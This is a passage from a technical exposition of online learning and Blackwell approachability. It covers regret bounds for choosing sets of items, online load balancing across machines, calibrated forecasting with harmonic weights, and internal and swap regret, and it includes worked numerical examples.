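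Let N be the number of selections the player may choose from. N is 120 if she may pick any three of ten shares, and about 1.7 × 10¹³ if she may pick any ten of a hundred. Kwon also allows the rules to exclude some selections, as long as all the permitted ones contain m items.

### Every selection as a separate action

The player could treat the N selections as N actions and use exponential weights. The regret against a selection in one round lies between −2m and 2m, so the general theorem with M = 2m, Δ = log N and K = 1 bounds the total regret by 4m√(T log N).

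This approach ignores the overlap between selections. The selections {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} share two items, so their earnings differ only by the gap between items 3 and 4. The d item totals determine all N selection totals, which suggests using a payoff vector with d coordinates instead of N.

### A payoff coordinate for each item

For a selection p, let e_p be the vector with 1 in the coordinates of the selected items and 0 elsewhere. Kwon defines the payoff as

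r(p,b) = b − (⟨b, e_p⟩/m)**1**,

where **1** is the vector of ones. Coordinate i is the value of item i minus the average value of the items the player picked. For any other selection q, the coordinates of e_q sum to m, so

⟨r(p,b), e_q⟩ = ⟨b, e_q⟩ − ⟨b, e_p⟩,

which is the regret against q.

A mixed action a is now a probability distribution over selections. Its frequency vector lists, for each item, the probability that the player picks it. If L is the matrix whose rows are the vectors e_q, then Lᵀ maps a to its frequency vector, and L maps a payoff vector to the list of regrets against all N selections. The generator X is the set of frequency vectors, which is the image of the simplex of mixed actions under Lᵀ. By the linear-map rule, σ_X(r̄_T) is the largest average regret.

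The target C is the set of vectors y with ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in X. Each x is a weighted average of vectors e_q, so it is enough that ⟨y, e_q⟩ ≤ 0 for every permitted selection q. This inner product is the sum of the coordinates of y that belong to q. If the player may pick any m items, C consists of the vectors in which any m coordinates sum to at most 0.

This target is larger than the negative orthant when m is at least 2. For d = 3 and m = 2, it contains (1, −1, −1), whose pairs of coordinates sum to 0, 0 and −2. The player may have done worse than item 1, as long as no pair containing item 1 would have done better than she did.

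The set X generates C° because it is the convex hull of finitely many points and does not contain the origin.

### The check on the generator

Take any x in X. By the definition of X, some mixed action a has x as its frequency vector. If the player uses it, her expected earnings are ⟨b, x⟩ and

⟨r(a,b), x⟩ = ⟨b, x⟩ − (⟨b, x⟩/m)⟨**1**, x⟩ = ⟨b, x⟩ − ⟨b, x⟩ = 0

for every b. By the generating-set lemma, C is a B-set.

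Let d = 3, m = 2 and x = (1, 0.5, 0.5). The player must always pick item 1 and pick items 2 and 3 half the time each, so she plays {1, 2} and {1, 3} with probability 1/2 each. Suppose the opponent chooses b = (0.6, −0.2, 0.8).

- Her expected earnings are 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9, or 0.45 per item.
- The expected payoff vector is (0.15, −0.65, 0.35).
- Its inner product with x is 0.15 − 0.325 + 0.175 = 0.

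The selection she draws gives a nonzero inner product with x, 0.5 for {1, 2} and −0.5 for {1, 3}. She also has regret in this round, because {1, 3} would have earned 1.4, 0.5 more than her expected earnings. The condition only requires the expected inner product to be at most zero.

Checking the whole cone directly would be awkward. It contains directions such as (4, 2, 2), and no mixture picks an item with frequency 4. Suppose the coordinates of x sum to s > 0, and the player uses a mixture with frequency vector f. The inner product is then

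⟨b, x − (s/m)f⟩.

The opponent can reverse the sign of b, so this is non-positive for every b only if f = (m/s)x. The player would first have to show that (m/s)x is a frequency vector, which is not obvious when she knows only that x has a non-positive inner product with every member of C. Starting from X avoids this step because each member of X comes from a mixture. For (4, 2, 2), she plays the mixture for (1, 0.5, 0.5).

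### The bound

Since x/m is a probability vector for every x in X, Kwon uses its entropy as the regulariser:

h(x) = (x_1/m) log(x_1/m) + … + (x_d/m) log(x_d/m).

The general theorem needs three constants.

- The largest value of h on X is −log m, which it takes at each e_p. Its smallest value is at least −log d, the value at equal frequencies. So Δ is at most log(d/m).
- On probability vectors, the entropy regulariser has K = 1 when distance is the sum of absolute differences. Dividing x by m shrinks distances by a factor of m, so K = 1/m² here.
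- Each payoff coordinate is an item value minus an average of item values, so M = 2.

Substituting these into 2M√(ΔT/K) bounds the expected total regret by

4m√(T log(d/m)).

The bound is the same as for separate actions, except that log(d/m) replaces log N. For d = 10 and m = 3, log N = log 120 is about 4.79 and log(10/3) is about 1.20, so after 10,000 rounds the bound is 1,317 instead of 2,626, smaller by a factor of about two. For d = 1,000 and m = 50, the factor is about eight. When m is small compared with d, log N is roughly m log(d/m) or somewhat more, so the factor grows at least like √m.

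The bound also holds when the rules exclude some selections, but then it may not be the smaller of the two. If the rules allow only two selections of three items out of ten, log N is 0.69, which is less than 1.20.

For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Kwon adds 2m√(2T log(1/δ)) to account for the random draws. In the ten-item example with δ = 0.01, this term is 1,821, which is larger than the expected-regret bound. It is the same for both approaches, so the relative saving is smaller than in the expected-regret bound.

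### How much of the improvement is real

Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen (2010) had already achieved this rate in *Hedging Structured Concepts* with their Component Hedge algorithm. It keeps one frequency per item, multiplies each by an exponential factor after every round, and projects the result back onto X. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor when m divides d and m < d.

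The lower bound uses a game in which the items are divided into d/m blocks of m items, and the opponent gives all the items in a block the same value. A player can use her strategy for this game in an ordinary regret problem with one action per block and payoffs up to m times as large, by picking each action with probability equal to the share of her selection that lies in its block. Regret of order m√(T log(d/m)) is unavoidable in the ordinary problem over long enough play, so it is also unavoidable in the original game.

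If m is more than half of d, the player can get a smaller bound by choosing which d − m items to leave out. Her regret is the same as in a game where she picks the omitted items and their values have the opposite sign. When she chooses nine items out of ten, this lowers the bound from 11.7√T to 6.1√T.

The comparison with exponential weights is less favourable to Kwon's method than the two bounds suggest. Koolen and colleagues showed that, when the player may pick any m items, exponential weights over selections does much better than its general bound. Their analysis uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of payoffs. After an item has a loss, the algorithm picks every other item at least as often as before. Splitting a round into several rounds, each with a loss on only one item, therefore never reduces the algorithm's total loss. In each of these smaller rounds a selection loses at most 1 instead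 of m, which improves the bound.

For d = 10, m = 3 and 10,000 rounds, their formulas give the following bounds on expected regret:

| Method and analysis | Bound |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights over selections, general analysis | 943 |
| Exponential weights over selections, losses split by item | 541 |
| Component Hedge | 469 |

So most of the apparent improvement comes from a better analysis rather than a better algorithm. The splitting argument fails for some other families, such as directed spanning trees, and Koolen and colleagues left open whether exponential weights is really worse there.

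Fan, Maiti and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* that exponential weights is suboptimal for selections of m items under a different limit on the opponent. They bound the total loss of every selection by 1 in absolute value, so the opponent may put a loss of 1 on a single item and 0 on the rest. If m lies between log d and √d, exponential weights with any fixed step size then has worst-case regret of order √(Tm log(d/m)). Mirror descent on frequency vectors, with squares of the frequencies added to the entropy regulariser, achieves the optimal order √(T(m + log(d/m))), which is smaller by a factor of order √(log d).

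### Computing the frequencies

In each round of Kwon's strategy, the player first computes the frequency vector x_t that maximises the regularised total, then computes a mixture of selections with those frequencies.

When any m items are permitted, X consists of all vectors whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and sum to m. This set is called the capped simplex. The regularised maximiser has the form

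x_t(i) = min(1, c exp(η_{t−1} m B_i)),

where B_i is the total value of item i so far and c makes the frequencies sum to m. Item totals are enough here because the payoff vector subtracts the same number from every coordinate.

Suppose the exponentials for three items are 4, 1 and 1, and m = 2. Scaling them to sum to 2 gives 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The first frequency exceeds 1, so the player reduces it to 1 and divides the remaining 1 equally between the other two items. The result is (1, 0.5, 0.5), the direction in the worked example. With more items, she repeats this step if another frequency rises above 1. According to Koolen and colleagues, the procedure takes on the order of d² operations.

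With the regulariser ‖x‖²/2, the player would instead need to compute the Euclidean projection onto the capped simplex. *Projection onto the capped simplex* (Wang and Lu, 2015) gives a simple algorithm for this. But the general theorem's bound for this regulariser is of order √(mdT), which is much larger when d/m is large.

### Finding a mixture

Any frequency vector is a mixture of at most d selections, by Carathéodory's theorem, because X lies in a space of dimension d − 1. A linear program can find such a mixture, but *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) notes that this is often too slow for large problems.

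Warmuth and Kuzmin (2008), in *Randomized Online PCA Algorithms with Regret Bounds*, give a greedy method that takes order d² operations. It starts with a probability of 1 to assign. At each step it selects m items with positive remaining frequency, including every item whose remaining frequency equals the unassigned probability, since every remaining selection must contain such an item. It then gives this selection as much probability as it can while keeping the remaining frequencies achievable.

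For x = (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) and m = 2, the method can start with {1, 2}. This selection can have probability at most 0.4, because later selections must include item 3 with total probability 0.6. The remaining frequencies are then (0.4, 0.2, 0.6). The remaining probability is also 0.6, so every later selection must include item 3. The next one can be {1, 3}, again with probability 0.4, and the remaining probability of 0.2 goes to {2, 3}. The method works for every vector in the capped simplex, which proves that all these vectors are frequency vectors.

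*Distributed Optimization of M-Convex Functions Subject to Linear Constraints via Continuous Relaxation* (2026) uses another method, related to earlier random rounding schemes. The method lays the items end to end on a line, giving item i an interval of length x_i, for a total length of m. It then chooses a number u between 0 and 1 and selects the items whose intervals contain u, u + 1, …, u + m − 1. No item is selected twice, because no interval is longer than 1. If u is uniformly random, item i is selected with probability x_i.

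For (1, 0.5, 0.5), values of u below 0.5 give {1, 2} and larger values give {1, 3}. Listing every selection and its probability takes order d² operations, but the player only needs to draw one value of u and find the selection it gives.

Exponential weights over selections can also avoid storing N weights. The weight of a selection is the product of its items' weights w_i. Let W(j,k) be the total weight of all selections of k items from the first j. Then, for j and k at least 1,

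W(j,k) = W(j−1,k) + w_j W(j−1,k−1),

which fills a table of about dm entries. To draw a selection, the player goes through the items from last to first. If she still needs k of the first j items, she includes item j with probability w_j W(j−1,k−1)/W(j,k).

### When the player sees less

A website that shows three of ten articles gets click counts only for those three. The player, here the website, can estimate the missing values by dividing each observed value by the probability of picking that item. *A Further Efficient Algorithm with Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing regularised methods find these probabilities with Newton's method, where each iteration takes time of order d. A few iterations suffice in practice, but nobody has proved how many the regret guarantee requires.

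Their own algorithm avoids the optimisation. It adds random noise to the estimated item totals and picks the m best items. It estimates the reciprocals of the frequencies, without computing the frequencies themselves, by repeating the random choice and counting the repetitions until an item reappears. The expected computation per round is of order md(log(d/m) + 1), and the regret has the optimal order √(mdT).

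The player may see even less, only the total for her selection. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) address this case in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, using d parameters and product weights like those above. Correcting for the uncertainty of the estimates would normally destroy the product form, so they replace the correction with an upper bound that is linear in the selected items. They also keep every frequency away from 0 and 1, because the estimates would otherwise vary too much.

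If every selection's loss lies between −1 and 1, their algorithm's regret is of order √(dT log(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved that this rate is optimal up to a constant when δ is small and T is large. An earlier algorithm had the same rate, but its direct implementation stored a weight for each selection.

### Other families of selections

The same payoff vector works when the items are edges of a network and the player must choose a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a cycle. With 10 nodes, there are 45 possible edges and 10⁸ spanning trees, each with 9 edges. Log N is then about 18.4 and log(d/m) about 1.6, so Kwon's bound is 3.4 times smaller than the one for separate actions.

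The computation is harder because X is smaller than the capped simplex. For example, the frequencies of the three edges of a triangle can sum to at most 2, since no tree contains all three. Koolen and colleagues use extra variables, which represent flows through the network, to describe the set of frequency vectors. They project onto this set with numerical optimisation and solve a series of linear programs to find a mixture of trees.

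For some families, even finding the best fixed selection is NP-hard. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* gives the example of choosing a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every node once and returns to the start. The B-set check still gives an inner product of zero, but no known polynomial-time algorithm carries out the strategy for every network.

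## Case: balancing load across machines

Suppose the player spreads a job over d machines in every round. She chooses a split a, a list of shares that sum to 1, and then learns b(i), the cost of running the whole job on machine i, which lies between 0 and 1. Machine i's load in that round is a(i)b(i), and a⊙b stands for the list of all d loads. She wants a norm of the average load vector to be as low as it would have been under the best fixed split. If b̄_T is the average cost vector, her average regret is

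‖(a_1⊙b_1 + … + a_T⊙b_T)/T‖ − min_a ‖a⊙b̄_T‖.

Even-Dar, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced this problem in 2009 in *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions*. Their main example is the largest coordinate, the load of the busiest machine. Suppose a full unit of work always adds a load of b(1) = 1 on the first machine or b(2) = 0.5 on the second. The best split is (1/3, 2/3), which gives both machines a load of 1/3. If only the sum of the loads mattered, the player would send everything to the second machine, and the problem would be ordinary regret. For the p-norm with p > 1, the best shares are proportional to b(i)^(−p/(p−1)), which gives (1/5, 4/5) when p = 2.

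The player's action is the split itself, so she draws nothing at random. If she had to send each job to a single machine, drawn with probabilities a, the draws would add an error of order √((log d)/T).

### What the payoff must record

The player can't average her regrets from individual rounds here, as she did in the earlier regret games, because the norm of a sum is not the sum of the norms. Suppose the costs alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the player always splits the job evenly. Her largest load in each round is 1/2, and she could have had 0 by using the free machine. But after an even number of rounds, both machines have an average load of 1/4, and no fixed split does better.

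The average loads alone don't determine regret either. Loads of (1/2, 0) can come from sending everything to machine 1 at costs (1/2, 1), which gives a regret of 1/6. They can also come from an even split at costs (1, 0), which gives a regret of 1/2. So the payoff has to include the raw costs:

r(a,b) = (a⊙b, b).

It has 2d coordinates, and the player has no influence on the last d of them.

### The target and its convexity

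For a cost vector c, let F(c) be the smallest value of ‖a⊙c‖ over all splits a. The target C is the set of pairs (y, c) with no negative coordinates and ‖y‖ ≤ F(c). The average payoff is in C exactly when the player has no regret. C is a cone because scaling y and c by the same positive number scales both sides of the inequality by that number.

C is convex if F is concave, since then

‖y + y′‖ ≤ ‖y‖ + ‖y′‖ ≤ F(c) + F(c′) ≤ F(c + c′).

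To prove that F is concave, suppose first that all costs are positive. A load vector z comes from a split of the job exactly when the shares z_i/c_i sum to 1. Dividing any other nonzero, non-negative z by the sum of these ratios gives a possible load vector, so

F(c) = min over z of ‖z‖H_z(c), where H_z(c) = 1/(z_1/c_1 + … + z_d/c_d).

A minimum of concave functions is concave, so it is enough to check H_z. Write H = H_z(c) and H′ = H_z(c′). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

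(H + H′)²/(c_i + c′_i) ≤ H²/c_i + H′²/c′_i.

Multiplying by z_i and summing over i gives (H + H′)²/H_z(c + c′) ≤ H + H′, which rearranges to H_z(c + c′) ≥ H + H′. The case of zero costs follows by continuity. The argument works for every norm, although *Improved algorithms for online load balancing* (Liu, Hatano and Takimoto, 2020) lists the concavity of F as an assumption.

For p < 1 the cost function is concave rather than convex, and Even-Dar and colleagues proved that average regret need not vanish. Take two machines and p = 1/2, so that loads (y_1, y_2) cost (√y_1 + √y_2)². The best fixed split sends everything to the machine with the lower average charge. Let the opponent charge 1 for both machines in the first half of the game. In the second half, he charges 1 for the machine with the larger load so far and 1/2 for the other, so the best fixed split has a cost of 3/4.

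The player's final cost is a concave function of her average shares in the two halves, so it is lowest at an extreme choice. Staying with one machine throughout is the best extreme choice and gives a cost of 1, so her regret is at least 1/4 however long the game lasts. Yet the response condition holds, because a player who knew the costs could use the machine with the lower cost. The response condition therefore does not guarantee approachability when the target is not convex.

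### From responses to an oracle

The response condition holds for a norm. If the player knew b, she could use a best split a* for it. Then ‖a*⊙b‖ = F(b), so the payoff (a*⊙b, b) is in C. For costs (1, 0.5), this payoff is (1/3, 1/3, 1, 1/2). As in the regret games, the opponent's mixed actions need no separate check, because the payoff is linear in b.

The B-set condition is harder to see. Write a direction in C° as x = (u, v), where u multiplies the loads and v the costs. Then

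⟨r(a,b), x⟩ = b(1)(a(1)u_1 + v_1) + … + b(d)(a(d)u_d + v_d),

and the player needs a single split that makes this non-positive for every b. Because she has a response to every b, the minimax theorem guarantees that such a split exists, as it does for other convex targets. (At this step, the proof by Liu and colleagues has an equality that should be an inequality, which does not affect the result.)

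The worst b is 1 wherever a(i)u_i + v_i is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the player chooses the split a that minimises the sum of the positive parts of these d numbers. The player can find it with a linear program that minimises β_1 + … + β_d over splits a and non-negative numbers β_i with β_i ≥ a(i)u_i + v_i.

For directions in C°, there is also a formula for the split. The minimum is zero, so some split has a(i)u_i ≤ −v_i for every i. No v_i is positive, because C contains every vector with zero loads and a single nonzero cost. If some u_i is zero or negative, the player can therefore send the whole job to machine i. Otherwise, machine i can take a share of at most −v_i/u_i. These limits add up to at least 1, so she can divide the job in proportion to them.

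For the largest load, the vector x = (1/2, 1/2, −1/9, −4/9) is in C° because F(c) ≤ c_1/9 + 4c_2/9. The machines' shares can be at most 2/9 and 8/9, so the player uses (1/5, 4/5). The response to costs (1, 0.5) fails because it gives machine 1 a share of 1/3, which makes the inner product positive, at 1/18, against costs (1, 0).

### Kwon's bound

To turn distance from the target into regret, let (y, c) be the average payoff and (y′, c′) any point of C. Then

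‖y‖ − F(c) ≤ ‖y − y′‖ + F(c′) − F(c) ≤ ‖y − y′‖ + max_a ‖a⊙(c′ − c)‖.

The last step holds because the best split for c is also available at c′. Kwon uses the right-hand side as a norm on payoffs. For p-norms, this norm is the p-norm of y − y′ plus the largest absolute coordinate of c − c′. The part of the dual unit ball inside C° is then a generator X for which average regret is at most σ_X(r̄_T).

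His regulariser for p > 1 treats loads and costs differently:

h(u,v) = ½A‖u‖_2² + ½‖v‖_q², with A = min(d^(1−2/p), 1) and q = 1 + 1/(2 log d − 1).

The constants in the general theorem are then Δ = 1, M = 2 and K = min(A, 1/(e(2 log d − 1))), so average regret is at most

(4/√T) max(d^(1/p−1/2), √(2e log d)).

(For d = 2 this q is outside the range from 1 to 2 that the proof needs, but q = 2 gives a bound that is no worse.)

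For p ≥ 2 the second term is larger, so regret grows only with √(log d). For smaller p the first term can be larger, and with 1,000 machines it is larger below about p = 1.31. As p falls to 1, the bound rises to 4√(d/T). The bound must be loose near p = 1, because the p-norm there is almost the same as the sum, and at p = 1 the problem is ordinary regret, with a rate of √((log d)/T).

### Other strategies for the busiest machine

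Even-Dar and colleagues first applied Blackwell's strategy to the target C. This gives regret of order √(d/T), but they found no easy way to compute the projections. For the busiest machine they designed a simpler algorithm, which they call DIFF. With two machines, it starts from an even split and changes the first share by

(a_t(2)b_t(2) − a_t(1)b_t(1))/√T

after each round, moving work towards the machine whose load was lower. If T = 10,000 and the costs are always (1, 0.5), the first share falls from 0.5 to 0.4975 after one round. Its distance from the ideal 1/3 then keeps shrinking by 1.5% per round. For more machines, they arrange copies of the algorithm in a binary tree, where each copy divides work between two groups. The regret is of order (log d)/√T.

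The small steps matter when an opponent chooses the loads. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2010), in *Learning with Global Cost in Stochastic Environments*, showed that a player who instead sends every job to the machine with the lowest total load so far has total regret of order √T when the loads are random. But an opponent who gives each job a load of 1 on the machine this player uses and 0 on the other can keep both average loads at about 1/2, when splitting each job evenly would have brought them down to 1/4.

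Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari improved the rate to √((log d)/T) in *Online Learning* (2010), but their proof gives no algorithm. Liu and colleagues found the first polynomial-time algorithm with this rate. It runs one learning algorithm for the load half of the direction and another for the cost half. In each round it solves the linear program above to find a split, and a second-order cone program to find the point of the target farthest in the current direction. Kwon's bound gives the same rate and also covers other norms.

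These bounds become informative only after many rounds. An even split never puts a load above 1/d on any machine, so its regret is at most 1/d without any learning. The next table shows how many rounds it takes for each bound to fall below 1/d.

| Strategy | Bound on average regret | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's strategy | √(2(d + 1)/T) | 2,200 | 2.0 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 2√(2 log(4d)/T) | 3,000 | 480,000 |
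| Kwon, largest load | 4√(2e log d/T) | 20,000 | 4.0 million |

The first bound follows from the bound M/√T for cones, because payoffs have length at most √(d + 1) and regret is at most √2 times the Euclidean distance to C. Kwon's bound has a larger constant, so it is smaller than Blackwell's only above about 240 machines.

It is unclear how far these rates are from the best possible. In 2021 Kwon could find no lower bound for any fixed cost function of this kind. Even-Dar and colleagues gave a lower bound, but their cost function changes with T. The usual proof with coin tosses requires that the player's choices not affect her expected result, but here they do. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two machines costs 1 and which costs 0. A player who always uses the less loaded machine keeps the two total loads within 1 of each other. Her expected total regret is then at most 3/4 after any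 number of rounds, so these coin tosses cannot force average regret of order 1/√T.

### Following a moving point of the target

In the response-based strategy of Bernstein and Shimkin, the player keeps a list of points s_1, …, s_T in C with average s̄_T, and makes the average payoff follow that average. She may choose the first action and the first point freely. After T rounds,

- she computes the gap x = r̄_T − s̄_T;
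- in the scalar game with payoff ⟨r(a,b), x⟩, she finds an optimal split a_{T+1} for herself and optimal costs b* for the opponent;
- she finds a response a* to b* and adds s_{T+1} = r(a*, b*) to the list;
- she plays a_{T+1}.

Let v be the value of the scalar game. Her split keeps ⟨r_{T+1}, x⟩ at or below v whatever the opponent does. Against b*, every split gives at least v, including a*, so ⟨s_{T+1}, x⟩ is at least v. Therefore

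⟨r_{T+1} − s_{T+1}, x⟩ ≤ 0.

Blackwell's proof uses the same inequality, with the nearest point in place of s̄_T. The same recursion gives ‖r̄_T − s̄_T‖ ≤ ρ/√T, where ρ is again the largest distance between two payoffs. Since C is convex, it contains s̄_T, so the average payoff is within ρ/√T of C. In load balancing, ρ is at most √(d + 2), so regret is at most √(2(d + 2)/T), which is almost the same bound as for Blackwell's strategy.

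For example, suppose the gap is x = (0.05, 0.025, −0.01, −0.01). The scalar game has payoff

b(1)(0.05a(1) − 0.01) + b(2)(0.025a(2) − 0.01).

The player's optimal split is (0.2, 0.8), which keeps the payoff to at most 0.01. The opponent's optimal costs are (0.5, 1), and the response to them is (2/3, 1/3). This makes the new point of the target (1/3, 1/3, 0.5, 1), whose inner product with x is exactly 0.01. The player uses the response only to calculate this point. If she played (2/3, 1/3), costs of (1, 0) would raise the payoff to 0.023.

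The strategy described so far also closes gaps that favour the player. Lower loads never hurt her, and higher raw costs only raise the benchmark. She can therefore set negative load coordinates and positive cost coordinates of x to zero before solving the scalar game. Bernstein and Shimkin show that such changes keep the guarantee. She may also play anything while the average payoff is in C, if she resets the gap to zero each time.

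### When the benchmark is out of reach

Responses can also define a target. For any choice of response to each b, the convex hull of the resulting payoffs satisfies the response condition by construction, so its closure is approachable. This target is useful when the best cost in hindsight is not concave and the player cannot match that cost.

Suppose the player wants the average of a number to be close to zero. Her first action gives 1 if the opponent shows heads and −3 if he shows tails. Her second gives 3 and −1. If the opponent shows heads for m rounds, the best fixed action averages 1, and she can match it only by using her first action in almost every round. If he then shows tails for m/3 rounds, the best fixed action averages 0, and she again needs her first action in almost every round to match it. After another 2m/3 rounds of tails, an even mixture of the two actions would have averaged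 0, but her own average is about −1/3 at best.

She can achieve the smallest concave function above the original benchmark. Here that function equals 1 whatever the opponent does, so she can keep the average between −1 and 1 in the limit. This is still better than any fixed mixed action, which can guarantee only a range from −2 to 2. The concave function may be difficult to compute in larger games, but Bernstein and Shimkin's strategy needs only the responses.

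They treat two other problems in the same way. In one, the player maximises her average reward while keeping average costs within limits, as when she combines classifiers to detect as many true cases as possible without too many false alarms. In the other, she maximises the ratio of total reward to total cost. If the best ratio in hindsight is above the one she could guarantee in a single round, the strategy also achieves a ratio strictly above that guarantee. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, in *Approachability in unknown games* (2014), handle possibly non-convex cost functions by building a chosen response function into the benchmark. Kwon gives the rate of their method as T^(−1/4).

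### Responding to calibrated forecasts

If the player had good forecasts of the costs, she could play the responses directly. Suppose that in each round she forecasts a cost vector f and uses the best split a(f) for it. Her average payoff over the rounds with forecast f is then r(a(f), b̄_f), where b̄_f is the average cost vector over those rounds. If the forecasts are calibrated, b̄_f is close to f, so this payoff is close to r(a(f), f), which is in C. Since C is convex, her overall average payoff is also close to C. Perchet uses this argument to show that calibration leads to approachability for convex sets in general.

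For load balancing, the error of a forecast f is the largest coordinate of |b̄_f − f|, and the average error weights each forecast by the number of rounds in which it was made. Average regret is at most twice the average error. Suppose the player forecasts (1, 0.5) and the costs in those rounds average (0.96, 0.52). Her split of (1/3, 2/3) gives a largest load of 0.347, while the best split would have given 0.337. Her average regret over these rounds is about 0.009, well below the bound of 2 × 0.04 = 0.08.

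A forecaster who announces a single vector in each round cannot be calibrated against every opponent. The opponent can set a machine's cost to 1 if the forecast for that machine is below 1/2 and to 0 otherwise, so the forecasts are always wrong by at least 1/2. The forecaster therefore needs a probability distribution over forecasts. In load balancing she doesn't have to draw from it, because she can average the best splits for each forecast, weighted by the same probabilities, and play the result.

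Calibrated forecasts are hard to find when there are many machines. Standard methods choose forecasts from a grid, which for 10 machines and a spacing of 0.1 has 11¹⁰ points, or about 26 billion. The number of rounds needed also grows exponentially with the number of machines. Bernstein and Shimkin gave this as a reason for avoiding forecasts.

### Harmonic weights

In *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, Fishelson and Mohri (2026) avoid the grid by making forecasts from past outcomes. Their method applies to load balancing as follows.

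- After each round, the player computes a weighted average of all the cost vectors so far. The latest has weight 1, the one before it 1/3, then 1/5 and so on, divided by the sum of the weights. She stores this average as a forecast.
- She computes the best split for the new forecast and stores it too.
- In the next round she plays a weighted average of all the stored splits, again with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the latest.

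Suppose the costs are (1, 0.5) in round 1 and (0.5, 1) in round 2, and she wants to keep the largest load low. The first stored forecast is (1, 0.5), so she plays (1/3, 2/3) in round 2. The second forecast is (0.625, 0.875), and its best split is (7/12, 5/12). In round 3 she gives this split a weight of 3/4 and the older one 1/4, so she plays (25/48, 23/48).

The forecasts do not depend on the length of the game, the accuracy she wants or how she measures error. The number of rounds needed for an average calibration error of at most ε is as follows.

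| What the forecaster predicts | Measure of error | Earlier methods | Harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| d numbers between 0 and 1 | largest coordinate | (1/ε)^O(d) | d^O(1/ε) |
| probabilities of d outcomes | sum of coordinates | (1/ε)^O(d) or d^O(log(1/ε)/ε²) | d^O(1/ε) |
| a point in the d-dimensional unit ball | Euclidean length | exp(O(log(1/ε)/ε²)) | exp(O(1/ε)) |

Cost vectors belong in the first row. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds now grows polynomially with the number of machines, instead of exponentially as before.

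The proof compares the player's average payoff with the average of r(a(f_s), f_s) over all stored forecasts f_s, which is in C. Expand each forecast into the past costs it averages. The difference then becomes a sum of terms r(a(f_s), b_t), one for each pair of rounds s and t. Up to normalising factors of order log T, their weights are

1/(2(t − s) − 1).

This weight is positive if the costs b_t were still to come when the player used the split, and negative if b_t went into the forecast. The absolute values of the weights add up to order T log T, but the weights form a version of the discrete Hilbert transform, a matrix whose positive and negative entries largely cancel. For any numbers g_t and k_s between −1 and 1, the sum of g_t k_s/(2(t − s) − 1) over all pairs is at most πT/2. Dividing by T and by the normalising factors leaves an error of order 1/log T.

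To apply this to machine i, let g_t be its cost in round t and k_s its share in the split for f_s. Each average load and each average cost is then within order 1/log T of its value at a point of the target. The regret for the busiest machine is therefore of order 1/log T, regardless of the number of machines. The calibration bound would have given (log d)/log T. Fishelson and Mohri prove the dimension-free rate for any approachability game where costs and actions both lie in cubes, or where either set is a Euclidean ball.

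This rate is poor for load balancing alone. Halving a bound of order 1/log T requires squaring the number of rounds, whereas halving one of order 1/√T requires only four times as many. Other weights would not help much, because Fishelson and Mohri proved that no choice of weights within their family of algorithms improves the quantity behind their calibration bound by more than a constant factor.

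The forecasts are useful because many players can share them. One player may want to keep the busiest machine's load low, while another wants to keep the Euclidean norm of the loads low. Each applies her own response to the same forecasts and gets her own guarantee. The method also helps in single problems where the usual 1/√T bounds grow quickly with the dimension. Each round needs only one new response, and fast Fourier transforms reduce the computation of the forecasts to order d log² T operations per round on average. Related response-based methods exist for swap regret.

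## Case: regret for replacing one action by another

A player can have no external regret and still keep making the same mistake. Suppose she has three actions. In odd rounds she plays action 1 and the payoffs are (0.5, 0, 1). In even rounds she plays action 2 and the payoffs are (0, 1, 0). She earns 0.75 per round on average, while always playing action 1, 2 or 3 would have earned her 0.25, 0.5 or 0.5 respectively, so her regret against each fixed action is negative. But every time she played action 1, action 3 would have given her 0.5 more, so replacing action 1 by action 3 in those rounds would have raised her average by 0.25.

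Internal regret measures gains of this kind. With payoffs b(i) between 0 and 1, as before, let

R_T(i→j) = a_1(i)(b_1(j) − b_1(i)) + … + a_T(i)(b_T(j) − b_T(i)).

This is what the player would have gained by playing j whenever she played i. Her average internal regret is the largest R_T(i→j)/T over all pairs of actions. Swap regret allows any map φ from actions to actions, so that each action i has its own replacement φ(i). The gain from φ is

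R_T(φ) = R_T(1→φ(1)) + … + R_T(d→φ(d)),

and the average swap regret is the largest R_T(φ)/T. In the example, both internal and swap regret are 0.25.

Swap regret is at least as large as external regret, because φ may send every action to the same j. It is also at least as large as internal regret and at most d times as large, so over many rounds swap regret vanishes exactly when internal regret does. The factor d still matters when regret is small but positive. A player who always mixes d actions evenly has internal regret of at most 1/d. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) makes this point about equilibria. But if one action always pays 1 and the others pay 0, this player's swap regret is 1 − 1/d.

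An example like the first one needs at least three actions. With only two, replacing action 1 by action 2 is the same as always playing action 2, so internal and external regret coincide.

### One coordinate for each map

Let Φ be a set of N maps. Kwon gives the payoff vector one coordinate for each map:

r(i,b)_φ = b(φ(i)) − b(i).

The target is the negative orthant in N dimensions. For external regret, Φ contains the d constant maps, and for swap regret it contains all d^d maps. For internal regret it contains the d(d − 1) maps that send one action to another and leave the rest alone. (Kwon calls these transpositions, but a transposition would also send the second action to the first.)

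A direction x in the positive orthant gives each map a non-negative weight. Let W(i,j) be the total weight of the maps that send i to j. Every map sends i somewhere, so each row of W has the same sum s, the total weight of all the maps. If the player uses the mixed action a, then ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ is the sum of

a(i) W(i,j) (b(j) − b(i))

over all pairs i and j. In this sum, b(j) has the coefficient

a(1)W(1,j) + … + a(d)W(d,j) − s a(j).

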